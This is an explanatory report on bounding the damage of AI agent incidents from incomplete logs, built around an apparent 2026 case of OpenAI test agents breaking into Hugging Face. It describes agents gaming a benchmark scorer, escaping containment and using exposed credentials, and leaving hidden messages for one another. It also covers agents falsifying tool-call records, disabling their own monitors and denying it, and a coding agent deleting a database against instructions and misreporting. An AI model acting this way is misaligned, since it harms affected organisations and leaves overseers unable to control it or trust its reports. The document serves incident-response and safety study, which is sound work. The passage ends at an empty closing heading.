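# Estimating the blast radius of an AI agent incident when action records are incomplete

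## What is the blast radius of an agent incident, and why are its records incomplete?

The blast radius of an AI agent incident is all the systems, data and people it affected, plus the later effects of what the agent did. When an agent acts outside its authority, responders need a rough estimate of the blast radius within hours to help decide which systems to shut down, which customers to warn and whether to call a regulator. Action records are any stored traces of what the agent did, whoever holds them, and responders nearly always have to work from an incomplete set.

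### Agents, tool calls and incidents

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human supervision of each step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks "by autonomously interacting with the world". *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adopts a European Union definition that emphasizes "goals rather than isolated tasks". This distinction matters for measuring damage because a goal takes many steps. An agent incident is therefore usually a sequence of actions, any of which may have affected something, rather than a single bad output.

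The agent works in a loop. The model receives its instructions and whatever information it has gathered, and it picks an action. The software around the model carries the action out, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next round. Each request to act on something outside the model is a tool call: running a command, querying a database, sending an email. The transcript is the stored sequence of one agent run, with its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, took apart the stored files of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. They found that its transcripts pair each tool call with its result through a shared identifier, and that the result carries a timestamp and a marker for errors. With an intact transcript, then, an investigator can go down the list and see which calls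 the tool reported as successful. (Reported, because a mail program can accept a message that later bounces.)

Ezell and colleagues define an agent incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. They compare it with the OECD's notion of a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. On the first day of a case, nobody can reliably tell an incident from a hazard because responders are still trying to find out whether harm followed. It is safer to treat any action outside the agent's authority as an incident and revise the classification later.

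Ordinary cybersecurity reporting assumes an attacker and a victim, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out. In several cases in 2026, agents went past their intended limits into other people's systems with no attacker involved. One advantage for investigators is that the agent's operator may hold transcripts of the whole incident, which the victim of a human attacker never gets.

### Attempted, succeeded, exposed, harmed

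Suppose a firm runs an agent that sorts support tickets. One night the agent finds a stored password for the customer database and uses it to send 40 queries. Nine fail. The other 31 return the records of 2,000 customers, and the agent copies them into a folder that 300 employees can open. Three weeks later, a fraudster uses details from that folder to cheat one customer out of money.

There are four ways to measure the size of an incident: the actions the agent attempted, the actions that succeeded, the people whose data was exposed, and the people harmed. In this incident, the agent attempted 40 queries and 31 succeeded. Those 31 exposed the data of 2,000 customers, one of whom is known so far to have been harmed. The earlier measures don't always limit the later ones. An agent that leaves a password in a public place exposes accounts it never tried to open, and failed queries can do harm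 if there are enough of them to bring the database down.

Exposure without known use also occurs in real incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which, by OpenAI's account, models under test broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluation group, established that agents had acquired administrator credentials for an internal software repository, but it could not tell whether or how the agents used them.

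Public accounts tend to fail to distinguish the four. The headline of Smalley (2026), *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, describes an attempt, but the opening sentence describes a completed act involving more than 50 organisations. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), on which the article is based, separates successful access to staging environments, which are test copies of a site or service, from the probing of a wider set of websites. Smalley reports that most of the data the agents collected was already public, so the number of websites is a poor guide to exposure in this case.

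Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a description of every action an agent performed, or tried to perform, with a tool. A failed query against the payroll system, for example, is a reason to read that system's own log.

### Floor, truth and ceiling

Three sets organise the problem. Let E be the effects that evidence has established, T the effects that really occurred, and P the effects that were possible given what the agent could have done. If the evidence is sound and the list of possibilities is complete, then

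E ⊆ T ⊆ P

where the symbol ⊆ means "lies wholly inside". The size of E is the floor, the size of P is the ceiling, and the truth is somewhere between them.

Suppose the password in the example gives access to 50,000 customer records, and the database's log for that night shows that 2,000 of them left the database. The floor is 2,000 and the ceiling is 50,000. New evidence can raise the floor, and ruling something out, such as access to the payments table, lowers the ceiling. Neither figure is an estimate of the actual number, and it is a mistake to report either as one. Attempts, successes, exposure and harm each need their own floor and ceiling, because a log may establish the number of queries without showing how much harm they caused.

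The lower and upper bounds of a blast radius estimate draw on different information. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record format that stores which documents entered the model's input rather than those the agent could have queried. That is the right choice for explaining a decision, but a responder sizing an incident wants both, because the documents that entered the input support the lower bound and those the agent could have queried set the upper bound.

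False or misattributed records break the relation E ⊆ T. Suppose a nightly backup job uses the same database password as the agent, and 300 of the 2,000 logged records went to the backup. The "established" set then includes 300 customers whom the agent never touched. The true total might still exceed 2,000 if the agent read other records without leaving a trace, but the firm would be writing to the wrong 300 people. Schneider and Breitinger, whose work is reviewed in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha, 2026), treat whether an AI system caused a given event as a separate forensic question. An item belongs in the floor only once someone has attributed it to the agent. The relation T ⊆ P can also fail, when responders overlook a credential the agent had picked up and so set the ceiling too low.

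Sampling can help narrow the gap between floor and ceiling, which is often wide. Suppose the firm has 5,000 stored commands from the agent and no time to read them all. A reviewer draws 200 at random and finds that 20 touched customer data. The best estimate is 10%, or 500 commands, but another sample of 200 would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval allows for this chance variation, and here it runs from about 7% to 15%, or roughly 330 to 750 commands. The 95% means that if many reviewers each drew their own random sample and computed a range in the same way, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true share. The interval allows only for chance in the sampling, so if the agent issued another 2,000 commands that no system stored, the range does not cover them.

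### What each kind of record can show

Ezell and colleagues give the fullest early proposal for what to keep. Their activity log records all the agent's inputs and outputs separately for each component, including the model and the filters, parsers and other code around it. It includes prompts, outside material such as web pages, and the model's reasoning, responses and actions. Each entry has a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and the identity of the model or component that produced it. For tools, they also want a record of what the tool returned, how the agent got access to it, what errors arose, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

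Ezell and colleagues designed the list to explain why an incident happened. A responder who has to establish how far it went will rank the items differently. The model's reasoning is very useful for finding causes but is weak evidence of effects, while the state of a tool before and after is close to a direct measurement of the damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar list for developers and adds outcomes and rejected plans. Rejected plans help estimate the ceiling because they indicate what the agent had noticed it could do.

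In practice investigators piece the story together from five kinds of record.

| Action record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The order of events, each tool call with the result it returned, often the stated reasons | Effects after the tool returned; the work of background programs the agent left running |
| Tool-call log | That a call ran and when, sometimes for runs whose transcript is gone | The reasons for the call, and often the content of the result |
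| Identity and credential log | Which account signed in, and which keys and permissions it received | Which agent or person was using a shared account |
| Network log | Which addresses the agent's machines contacted, and how much data moved | The content of encrypted traffic; whether a request achieved anything |
| Target-side log | What the affected system received and what it did in response | Anything the agent did elsewhere |

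The limits in the right-hand column apply even when the record is intact. Ezell and colleagues describe a browser-operating agent whose log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Gruber and Hilgert found a similar limit on the reasoning recorded in OpenClaw's transcripts, because providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

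### How records fail

Some records are missing because they were never created. *Forensic Debt*, an essay by a veteran incident responder, says this usually happens because a company deployed its agent before anyone had built logging for agents. The law does not yet prevent this. The EU's AI Act requires logging over a system's lifetime, but, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, it does not specify fields for tool calls, writes to an agent's memory or work the agent delegates. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, have also been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest. Even OpenClaw, whose actions are well recorded, never stores the complete input it assembles for the model at each step.

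Other systems keep only a sample. A monitoring service might store one request in a hundred to save money, so an agent that deletes a single file has a 99% chance of leaving no entry there.

Transcripts can also have gaps or end early. METR estimated that resets of the agents' containers, the sealed-off environments in which they ran, erased 3 to 4% of activity in the period it studied. An unknown share of transcripts ended before the agent stopped running. In one case, a background program that an agent had started was still posting messages about three and a half hours after the transcript ended.

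Records can also expire before anyone investigates. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, and Gruber and Hilgert found that the clean-up routine runs when the program starts. A responder who restarts the agent may therefore delete logs more than a day old. As of 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected violations of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. Majid and colleagues examined agent activity that ran from March to September 2026. With 30-day retention, an investigation that opened at the end of September would find nothing from before the last days of August. The AI Act's six-month minimum is longer, but it can also expire before anyone recognises a compromise that built up slowly.

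Shared credentials make several actors look like one in the logs. The Non-Human & AI Identity Journal, a trade publication, describes a typical mismatch in which the agent's own record gives the task, but the infrastructure log gives only the name of a service account that many programs use. *Forensic Debt* notes that a single agent may also hold many keys and tokens across several cloud services, so its actions are logged under many different names. Clocks that disagree make the logs harder to combine, because the order of events in two logs may not match.

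Records can be false, which is worse than being missing. In the Hugging Face case, METR found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests.

Often the record exists but somebody else holds it. Logs on the target system belong to its owner, who may be a stranger, a competitor or a government. Majid and colleagues worked for 48 hours using only public data. The agents' methods had left some records erased or inaccessible, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data. Where several agents work together across organisations, the Singapore document makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent. That is sensible, but it doesn't help when the agents have improvised their own coordination on a service nobody assigned to them.

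Finally, there can be too much to read. METR's investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

### Which gaps statistics can repair

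If the chance of losing a record does not depend on what the agent did, the surviving records are a representative sample, and we can estimate the total by scaling them up. For example, if a service stores a random 10% of requests and those include 12 deletions, the agent made about 120, with a 95% interval of very roughly 60 to 210. But if the agent made most of its deletions through a connection that the service does not monitor, the same calculation still gives 120, which is too low, and there is no way to tell from the stored records by how much.

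Fixed-rate sampling is the clearest case of random loss, and loss from a power cut is usually random too. Falsification clearly depends on the agent's conduct. Gaps from records that were never made or are held by someone else also depend on it, though less obviously, because the agent's choice of route determined whether it passed a logging point and who controlled that point. When the agent shares a credential with a backup job, all the entries are present, but scaling can't separate the two without another record that distinguishes them. Expiry removes the oldest entries regardless of what they contain. A responder can project backwards from the surviving weeks only by assuming that the agent behaved the same way at the start, which is probably false for an incident that escalated.

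Container resets may not be random. METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents' own experiments with tampering caused some of them. One agent considered provoking a reset to clear part of its transcript, though METR found no case where an agent managed this on purpose. If the riskiest actions are also the most likely to crash the machine, losing records of 3 or 4% of the activity could mean losing a much larger share of the risky activity.

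When there are too many records to read, what responders miss depends on how they choose which ones to read. METR's first roughly 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way help explain how the attack worked, but they can't show what share of all the agents took part. A random sample of all the transcripts would support that estimate but could easily miss a rare act. If only one of 1,300 transcripts contains a destructive command, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 92% of the time.

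## How did the known scope of recent incidents change as evidence came in?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing is one of the best-documented agent incidents, and the published figures for its size changed repeatedly over the next six weeks. The largest apparent jump came on 26 August, when investigators counted about 700 attacking agents, up from one or two in earlier accounts, though much of that increase came from a change in what people were counting.

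OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. According to METR, its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, took over an unprotected third-party application, and used it to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Inside OpenAI, they left notes for one another in a shared store of software packages.

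### 16 to 21 July: two halves of one case

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it cut off the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials used by the company's services. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets, and it did not know which model was behind the attack.

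These findings were based on a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company also gave a looser figure, "tens of thousands of automated actions", which is the figure Axios used in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched any OpenAI data. Neither company knew yet that the other held evidence about the same incident, so each could have estimated the scope of only its own part. Three days later, OpenAI staff investigating an alert in their own research systems found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own intrusion. Its investigators had also found an OpenAI host name and the same outside storage account, according to OpenAI's August technical report.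 The programmer Simon Willison dates OpenAI's realisation to this exchange (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to "a combination" of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It called the findings preliminary and did not say how many agents or actions were involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions both models, although its headline attributes the breach to only one.

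OpenAI also said that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. METR later concluded that the agents already knew how to generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents' motive affects where a responder should search, because test solutions would probably be in datasets, while an agent trying to understand the scorer would look for source code.

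### 27 and 28 July: more detail and more victims

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. The company had recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the evidence came from logs that the agents had left on the third party's application. Hugging Face retrieved these logs while stopping the intrusion, then matched them against records from its own platform.

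The total had hardly changed since the first notice, but after eleven more days of work Hugging Face could say what the actions had reached. It reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark, and that the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries.

Of the 17,600 recovered actions, 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, according to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. More than a quarter of the actions therefore came before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Most of the 17,600 failed, as Hugging Face acknowledged and as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

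The figure of five datasets understates the scope because it covers only customer content. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company also reported access to an internal database, production clusters and some source-code repositories, and to one stored object that held 136 keys. The agents had also obtained permission to make changes, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised software that had reached users.

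On 28 July OpenAI reported that its agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and into "a few accounts" more during other evaluations. The agents used one of the four accounts as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of wider harm to the four services.

Corrections in the same week narrowed some claims. Early coverage reported that the agents had entered the systems of Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face then clarified that the agents had entered an application one of Modal's customers was running there, and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. Dubach records two further corrections. Hugging Face had confused the length of the whole campaign, about four and a half days, with the time the agents spent inside its systems, about two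 and a half days. It also withdrew wording that called the five datasets answer keys, and now said only that they appeared to be connected to the benchmark.

### August: a longer period and a count of agents

In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI traced the events back to May, when agents in training began leaving each other messages. In a technical report on 26 August, it said that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the machines that process datasets), gained full control of at least one underlying server and downloaded four private code repositories. In July, Hugging Face had described "a limited set of internal datasets", which was accurate but gave readers little idea of how much access the agents had gained.

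METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their findings on the same day. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents later joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts that number with the "one or two agents" in earlier accounts. OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company called METR's figure accurate.

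The figure of 700 comes from an AI classifier that read the transcripts and marked every agent that attacked Hugging Face's systems or did something clearly meant to help such an attack, such as searching the web for exposed credentials. The newspaper's phrase "directly attacked" is therefore too strong for some of these agents. The true number could also be lower than 700, because the classifier may have marked some agents wrongly and METR had time to check only a small share of its labels by hand.

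### Why the figures changed

The known scope changed partly because investigators received more records. METR's investigators began at the end of July with about 80 transcripts. They had about 285 by early August, and in the middle of the month OpenAI gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300. After the first visit, they did not feel able to draw confident conclusions. After the second, they still could not tell how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, and their own check suggested that they had records of only a minority of the activity related to the attack. They could not put the agents' large joint projects in order until they had the third set of transcripts, which is also when they learned of the falsified tool calls.

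The label PHASEONE appeared throughout the message board, and the investigators first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned from additional records that it was the name of an agent, usually the one assigning much of the work.

The search window also widened. Hugging Face's timeline covers 9 to 13 July, from the first action it recovered to the day it cut the agents off. OpenAI's timeline runs from early May to the second half of July, and the additional weeks contain events that may or may not count as part of the same incident. On 26 May, for example, agents found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off, agents in OpenAI's research environment gained administrator control of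 a cluster there. Some of them ran on a third model that was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The number of models involved is therefore two or three, depending on whether the 19 July event counts as part of the incident.

The unit being counted also changed, which explains most of the gap between "one or two" and 700. A model is a trained system, while an agent is a single run of it, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs. Hugging Face counted actions and referred to "the agent", and OpenAI named two models. Before METR, nobody with access to the records had published a count of agents, so the 700 replaced an impression readers had formed from the wording rather than an earlier measurement.

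Hugging Face probably could not have counted the agents. Its main source was the log of a single machine that the agents shared, where hundreds of agents can look like a single very busy agent. Dividing 17,600 actions by 700 agents gives about 25 each, which is surprisingly few for agents with such long transcripts. Hugging Face seems to have recovered the part of the work that passed through that machine or touched its own platform, while the rest stayed in OpenAI's records.

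The message board's totals depend heavily on the unit counted, even for the same store on the same day. OpenAI's copy of that part of the package store held about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million were entries the agents had written as communication. The agents had split each shared file into hundreds or thousands of entries. After METR's investigators put the pieces together, they had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items they could not sort.

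### Who set the limits of the review

The remaining reason is that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave some matters unexamined. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions concerned the agents' behaviour: which models took part, what they were told, how they reasoned and worked together, and whether they hid what they did. The agreed scope excluded the extent of the security compromise and whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information before publication.

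Critics replied that the review was not independent. They said the company under investigation had set the questions, supplied the data and edited the result, and that the investigators had a motive to be gentle because their access to the next incident depended on its goodwill.

METR acknowledged that it relies on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that these considerations had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It still stood by its substantive conclusions. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to do the analysis. On the first page of its report, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. METR also called the arrangement an "excellent precedent". *OpenAI, independent firms publish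 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes that phrase and lists things OpenAI still had not disclosed, such as the exact prompt it gave the agents.

On 3 August the investigators asked OpenAI for broader data. OpenAI chose to publish sooner with the data they already had and to let them describe the gaps. Nine days later, OpenAI invited them back to examine a much fuller set, after repeating their check and finding that their transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

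The restrictions on scope matter more than the redactions for estimating the incident's size. METR could test whether its transcripts were nearly complete for the period it studied, and the count of 700 doesn't seem to depend on any redacted passage. But an investigator can't report on systems that the agreement excludes. The public figures for what the agents took from Hugging Face come from Hugging Face and OpenAI, each working with outside specialists it had brought in. For other targets, the evidence consists of OpenAI's own statements and, since the autumn, the websites that Majid and colleagues traced from public data.

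### Revisions in human-caused breaches

Companies were revising breach figures long before AI agents, for similar reasons. In October 2023, Okta, which handles sign-ins for other companies, discovered that an intruder had been in its customer support system. Its investigators first looked for access to support cases, but the intruder had opened files from a different page, which produced a different type of log entry. Okta found those entries only after a customer gave it a suspicious internet address to search for. On 3 November it said that the intruder had reached files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total.

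At the end of that month Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system. The evidence had been in its logs from the beginning, but Okta found it only by following up a mismatch in file sizes. The intruder had run a standard report and downloaded the result. When Okta's staff ran the same report to see what it contained, they left its filters on, and their file was smaller than the one in the log. When they removed the filters, the sizes roughly matched. The figure of 134 remained correct for the files it described.

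Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. It told the US health department in July that the breach had affected 500 people, then raised the figure to 100 million by October and 190 million in January 2025. This 380,000-fold increase greatly overstates how much the company's real estimate changed, because 500 was a placeholder, the smallest number that puts a breach on the department's public list. In May, the chief executive of its parent company had already told Congress that the attack might involve a third of Americans, which would be over 100 million people. The October figure was the number of notices the company had sent so far, while it was still working through the stolen files.

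Estimates can also fall. In March 2022 Okta said that an earlier intrusion through a support contractor might have affected up to 366 customers. It had counted every customer whose data any of the contractor's staff had accessed over five days. A month later, outside investigators established that the intruder had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes and had looked at the accounts of two customers. Marriott's estimate fell less sharply. In November 2018 the hotel company announced that a breach of its reservation database had affected up to 500 million guests, and five weeks later it lowered the upper limit to about 383 million records. Many guests had more than one record, so the number of people was lower still.

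The type of figure published first helps explain the direction of these revisions. Okta in 2022 and Marriott in 2018 started with upper bounds, which later evidence could only lower if they were correct. Okta's 134 customers in 2023 and the events in Hugging Face's first log were lower bounds, and a correct lower bound can only stay the same or rise. Hugging Face's total rose by less than 4% because the company already had most of the log when it made its first statement.

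These cases don't show how large a typical revision is. Change Healthcare and Hugging Face are well known partly because their figures changed so much, and a company that later confirms its first count seldom gets further coverage. A fair estimate would need every notice sent to some regulator over several years, with the first and last count for each incident. No such study seems to exist. Until one does, responders have no good basis for multiplying a first count by a factor taken from a famous case.

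## Which evidence can establish what the agent did?

To count an action toward the floor, responders need a record showing that it happened and a link between that record and the agent. Records vary widely in how much trust they deserve, depending mostly on whether the agent could have altered them and whether anyone outside the company running the agent holds a copy. An outside copy matters even when the agent did not alter its logs, because the company has an interest in what they show.

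### Ranking the records

| Evidence | Could the agent have altered it? | Who else may hold a copy? | Use in the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-side and network logs | Only after taking control of the system that keeps them | The target's owner or a network provider | Enough alone, once something links the entry to the agent |
| Provider billing and access logs | Very unlikely | The model or cloud provider | Good proof of when and how much the agent ran, but rarely of what it did |
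| Transcripts | Sometimes | Usually nobody | Good if an outside record agrees |
| Files left behind | Yes, until someone copies them | Whoever hosts them | Proof that the file existed, though its contents may mislead |
| The agent's own account | Freely | Nobody | A lead to check |

Billing data is easy to overlook, but it can reveal gaps in the record. Suppose a transcript shows an agent idle from 2 to 4 a.m., but the model's provider billed the firm for 900 calls in those hours. Either another agent was using the same account or part of the record is missing.

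A record may deserve a lower rank if the agent gained control of the machine that stored it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face controlled at least one server, and OpenAI reports that they also had administrator-equivalent access to a connected cluster. A log stored only on such a machine is no more reliable than any other file the agents could edit.

Responders should also note when each record was copied and when the agent could first have changed it. METR worked from OpenAI's 20 July copy of the agents' message board. By 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on the cluster that ran the board, so they could have changed it before OpenAI copied it. METR searched its transcripts for attempts to edit or delete messages and found several, none successful. It thought significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out, because it had no transcripts from 19 July.

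A second copy of a record helps only if it came from a different source. The same agents often edited log files inside their own containers, but a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts METR read, so the edits didn't affect them. If OpenAI had produced the transcripts from the files in the containers, both copies would have had the same errors.

Files that an agent leaves on someone else's system can be informative. The agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform to send commands to captured Hugging Face machines and receive the results. Hugging Face was therefore hosting a partial record of the attack, including which machines had responded.

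### Matching one set of records against another

A transcript and a target-side log that agree are much stronger evidence than either alone, because the same mistake would have to appear in both. Before comparing them, an investigator has to align their clocks. The usual way is to find a distinctive event that appears in both, such as a query with an odd misspelling. If the database stamped it 92 seconds later than the transcript did, the investigator subtracts 92 seconds from every database entry. Clocks can drift, so the investigator also checks a second shared event near the end of the incident to see whether the gap stayed the same.

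The investigator then looks for identifiers that appear on both sides: credentials, network addresses, hostnames (machine names) and file hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that a file in the agent's storage came from the victim. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the agent may have changed the file after copying it. One of OpenAI's agents downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive from Hugging Face, encrypted it and uploaded it elsewhere on the platform in five parts, none of which would match the original's hash.

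Finally, the investigator assigns each action to a particular run of the agent. Suppose again that the support-ticket agent shares its database password with a nightly backup job. The database log lists 34 successful queries under that password, which returned 2,000 customer records, but the transcript lists only 31 queries. After aligning the clocks, the investigator matches 31 log entries to tool calls. The other three queries came from the backup server's hostname and returned 300 records, so the floor falls to 1,700 customers. Matching also keeps the investigator from counting an action several times when it appears in a transcript, a network log and a database log.

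OpenAI and Hugging Face matched identifiers in this way on 20 July and discovered that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had recovered, but OpenAI concluded from this only that the incidents might be the same. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the hostname of OpenAI's package store, which strengthened the link.

OpenAI was right to be cautious, because some of the credentials the agents used were already exposed on the internet, where two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. A hostname from inside OpenAI's research environment is much harder to explain by coincidence.

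These matches tied the actions to OpenAI's agents but did not show which run was responsible. Credentials did not reliably identify the run, because several agents could use the same one. One agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board for the others to use, and until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for the package store. Names were not reliable either, because the agents chose their own. On 13 July, 19 agents published cryptographic keys and began signing messages. A valid signature shows that the sender held a particular key, but METR's counts add up to only 429 signed messages out of roughly 63,000. For the rest, the investigators had to search the transcripts for the tool call that had written each message.

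A script can keep acting without the agent, so it makes sense to assign its actions to the run that launched it and to note separately which runs used the results. In the Hugging Face attack, one run read four result files from captured machines without connecting to the machines. That run belongs in the account of who saw the data, but counting it as another intrusion would inflate the total.

### Rebuilding missing times

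The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available, so METR's investigators estimated them. Agents often learned the real time while working, for example by checking the machine's date, and the investigators used these moments as fixed points. They then spaced each agent's steps evenly between consecutive fixed points.

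For example, suppose there are 20 steps between two fixed points at 14:00 and 14:10. The method puts the end of the fifth step at 14:02:30. If the first step was a command that ran for eight minutes and the other 19 steps took equal time, the fifth step ended at about 14:08:25, so the estimate is nearly six minutes too early.

METR tested the method by hiding one fixed point at a time and predicting it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But fixed points tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered the stretches where the method works best. The worst prediction was about nine hours off, in a stretch where fixed points were sparse.

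The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, including ten fixed points and ten actions in between whose times had been estimated. The fixed points were accurate to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. Because only ten estimates were checked, up to 26% of all the estimates could still have larger errors, at 95% confidence.

A timing error of a few minutes hardly matters for showing that an agent took part in an attack that lasted days, but it matters a lot for deciding which of several hundred agents sent a particular request. To identify the agent, the investigator should treat every run that fits within the likely error as a possible source, and leave the action unassigned if there are several. The action can still count towards the floor for the incident as a whole.

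### What falsified entries do to a floor

A falsified entry, like those in over 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, can add a false effect to the floor by recording something that never happened. It can also hide a real action, which makes the floor too low. That error is less serious because a floor is only a minimum, but the ceiling must still account for the hidden action, so responders shouldn't use a suspect transcript to rule anything out.

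Suppose 1,000 transcripts show 500 file deletions, 40 of them in transcripts with known false entries. The storage system's log confirms 25 of those 40. The responder can then include 485 deletions in the lower bound and list the other 15 as unconfirmed.

That figure still includes the 460 deletions from transcripts where nobody has found a problem. METR expects its count of affected transcripts to be too low, because its AI classifier missed several cases the investigators knew about. A stricter floor would include only deletions that the storage log confirms, and it is the better choice for any number the company intends to publish as established.

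Discarding every affected transcript would be too strict, because the agents' preparations for falsifying entries were visible in the transcripts. An investigator may therefore be able to find the point after which a transcript needs outside confirmation and keep what came before. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, but the false entries would mislead a responder just the same.

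### The agent's own account

Asking an agent what it did is the quickest way to find out, but its answer can be badly wrong. In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, despite an instruction to make no changes. When he asked, the agent admitted the deletion but told him that he could not restore the data. He tried, and the restoration worked. Lemkin said the agent had earlier invented data and produced false reports that covered up faults in the software.

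In October 2026 an agent made the opposite error. A GPT-6 Astra agent working on code inside OpenAI removed its own monitor while copying material from another project, then told the programmer that it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Three days earlier, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. OpenAI could not say whether the agents had been following instructions too eagerly or trying to avoid oversight, and the reason was still unknown two days after its disclosure, when Zorz (2026) covered the case in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Whatever the motive, the denial was worthless as evidence, and removing the monitor left one fewer record to check it against.

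Labels an agent writes while working are also part of its own account of what it did. One agent in the Hugging Face attack submitted a malicious draft change to a private code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. An investigator who searched only the descriptions would have missed it.

An agent can also be wrong without intending to deceive. A container reset returns an agent's memory to an earlier state, and METR found one agent puzzling over messages it did not remember sending. A new run of the same model doesn't help, because it has no memory of the old run and can only guess or read the same records as everyone else. METR could not even try this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

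Only a few studies have measured how honestly models report their own misconduct. In tests that the safety group Apollo Research published in December 2024, OpenAI's o1 model continued to deceive in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions. A year later, OpenAI researchers reported training a version of GPT-5 to write a separate confession after its answer, rewarding the confession only for honesty. On average across their tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases.

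The 4.4% in the second result is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so it is less reassuring than it looks. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of the cases, it hid its misconduct in about 22% of those. Neither study tested whether a model could accurately list the systems it had touched, which is what a responder wants to know. An admission is still useful because it suggests where to look first, but a denial shouldn't remove anything from the ceiling.

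### Letting AI read the logs

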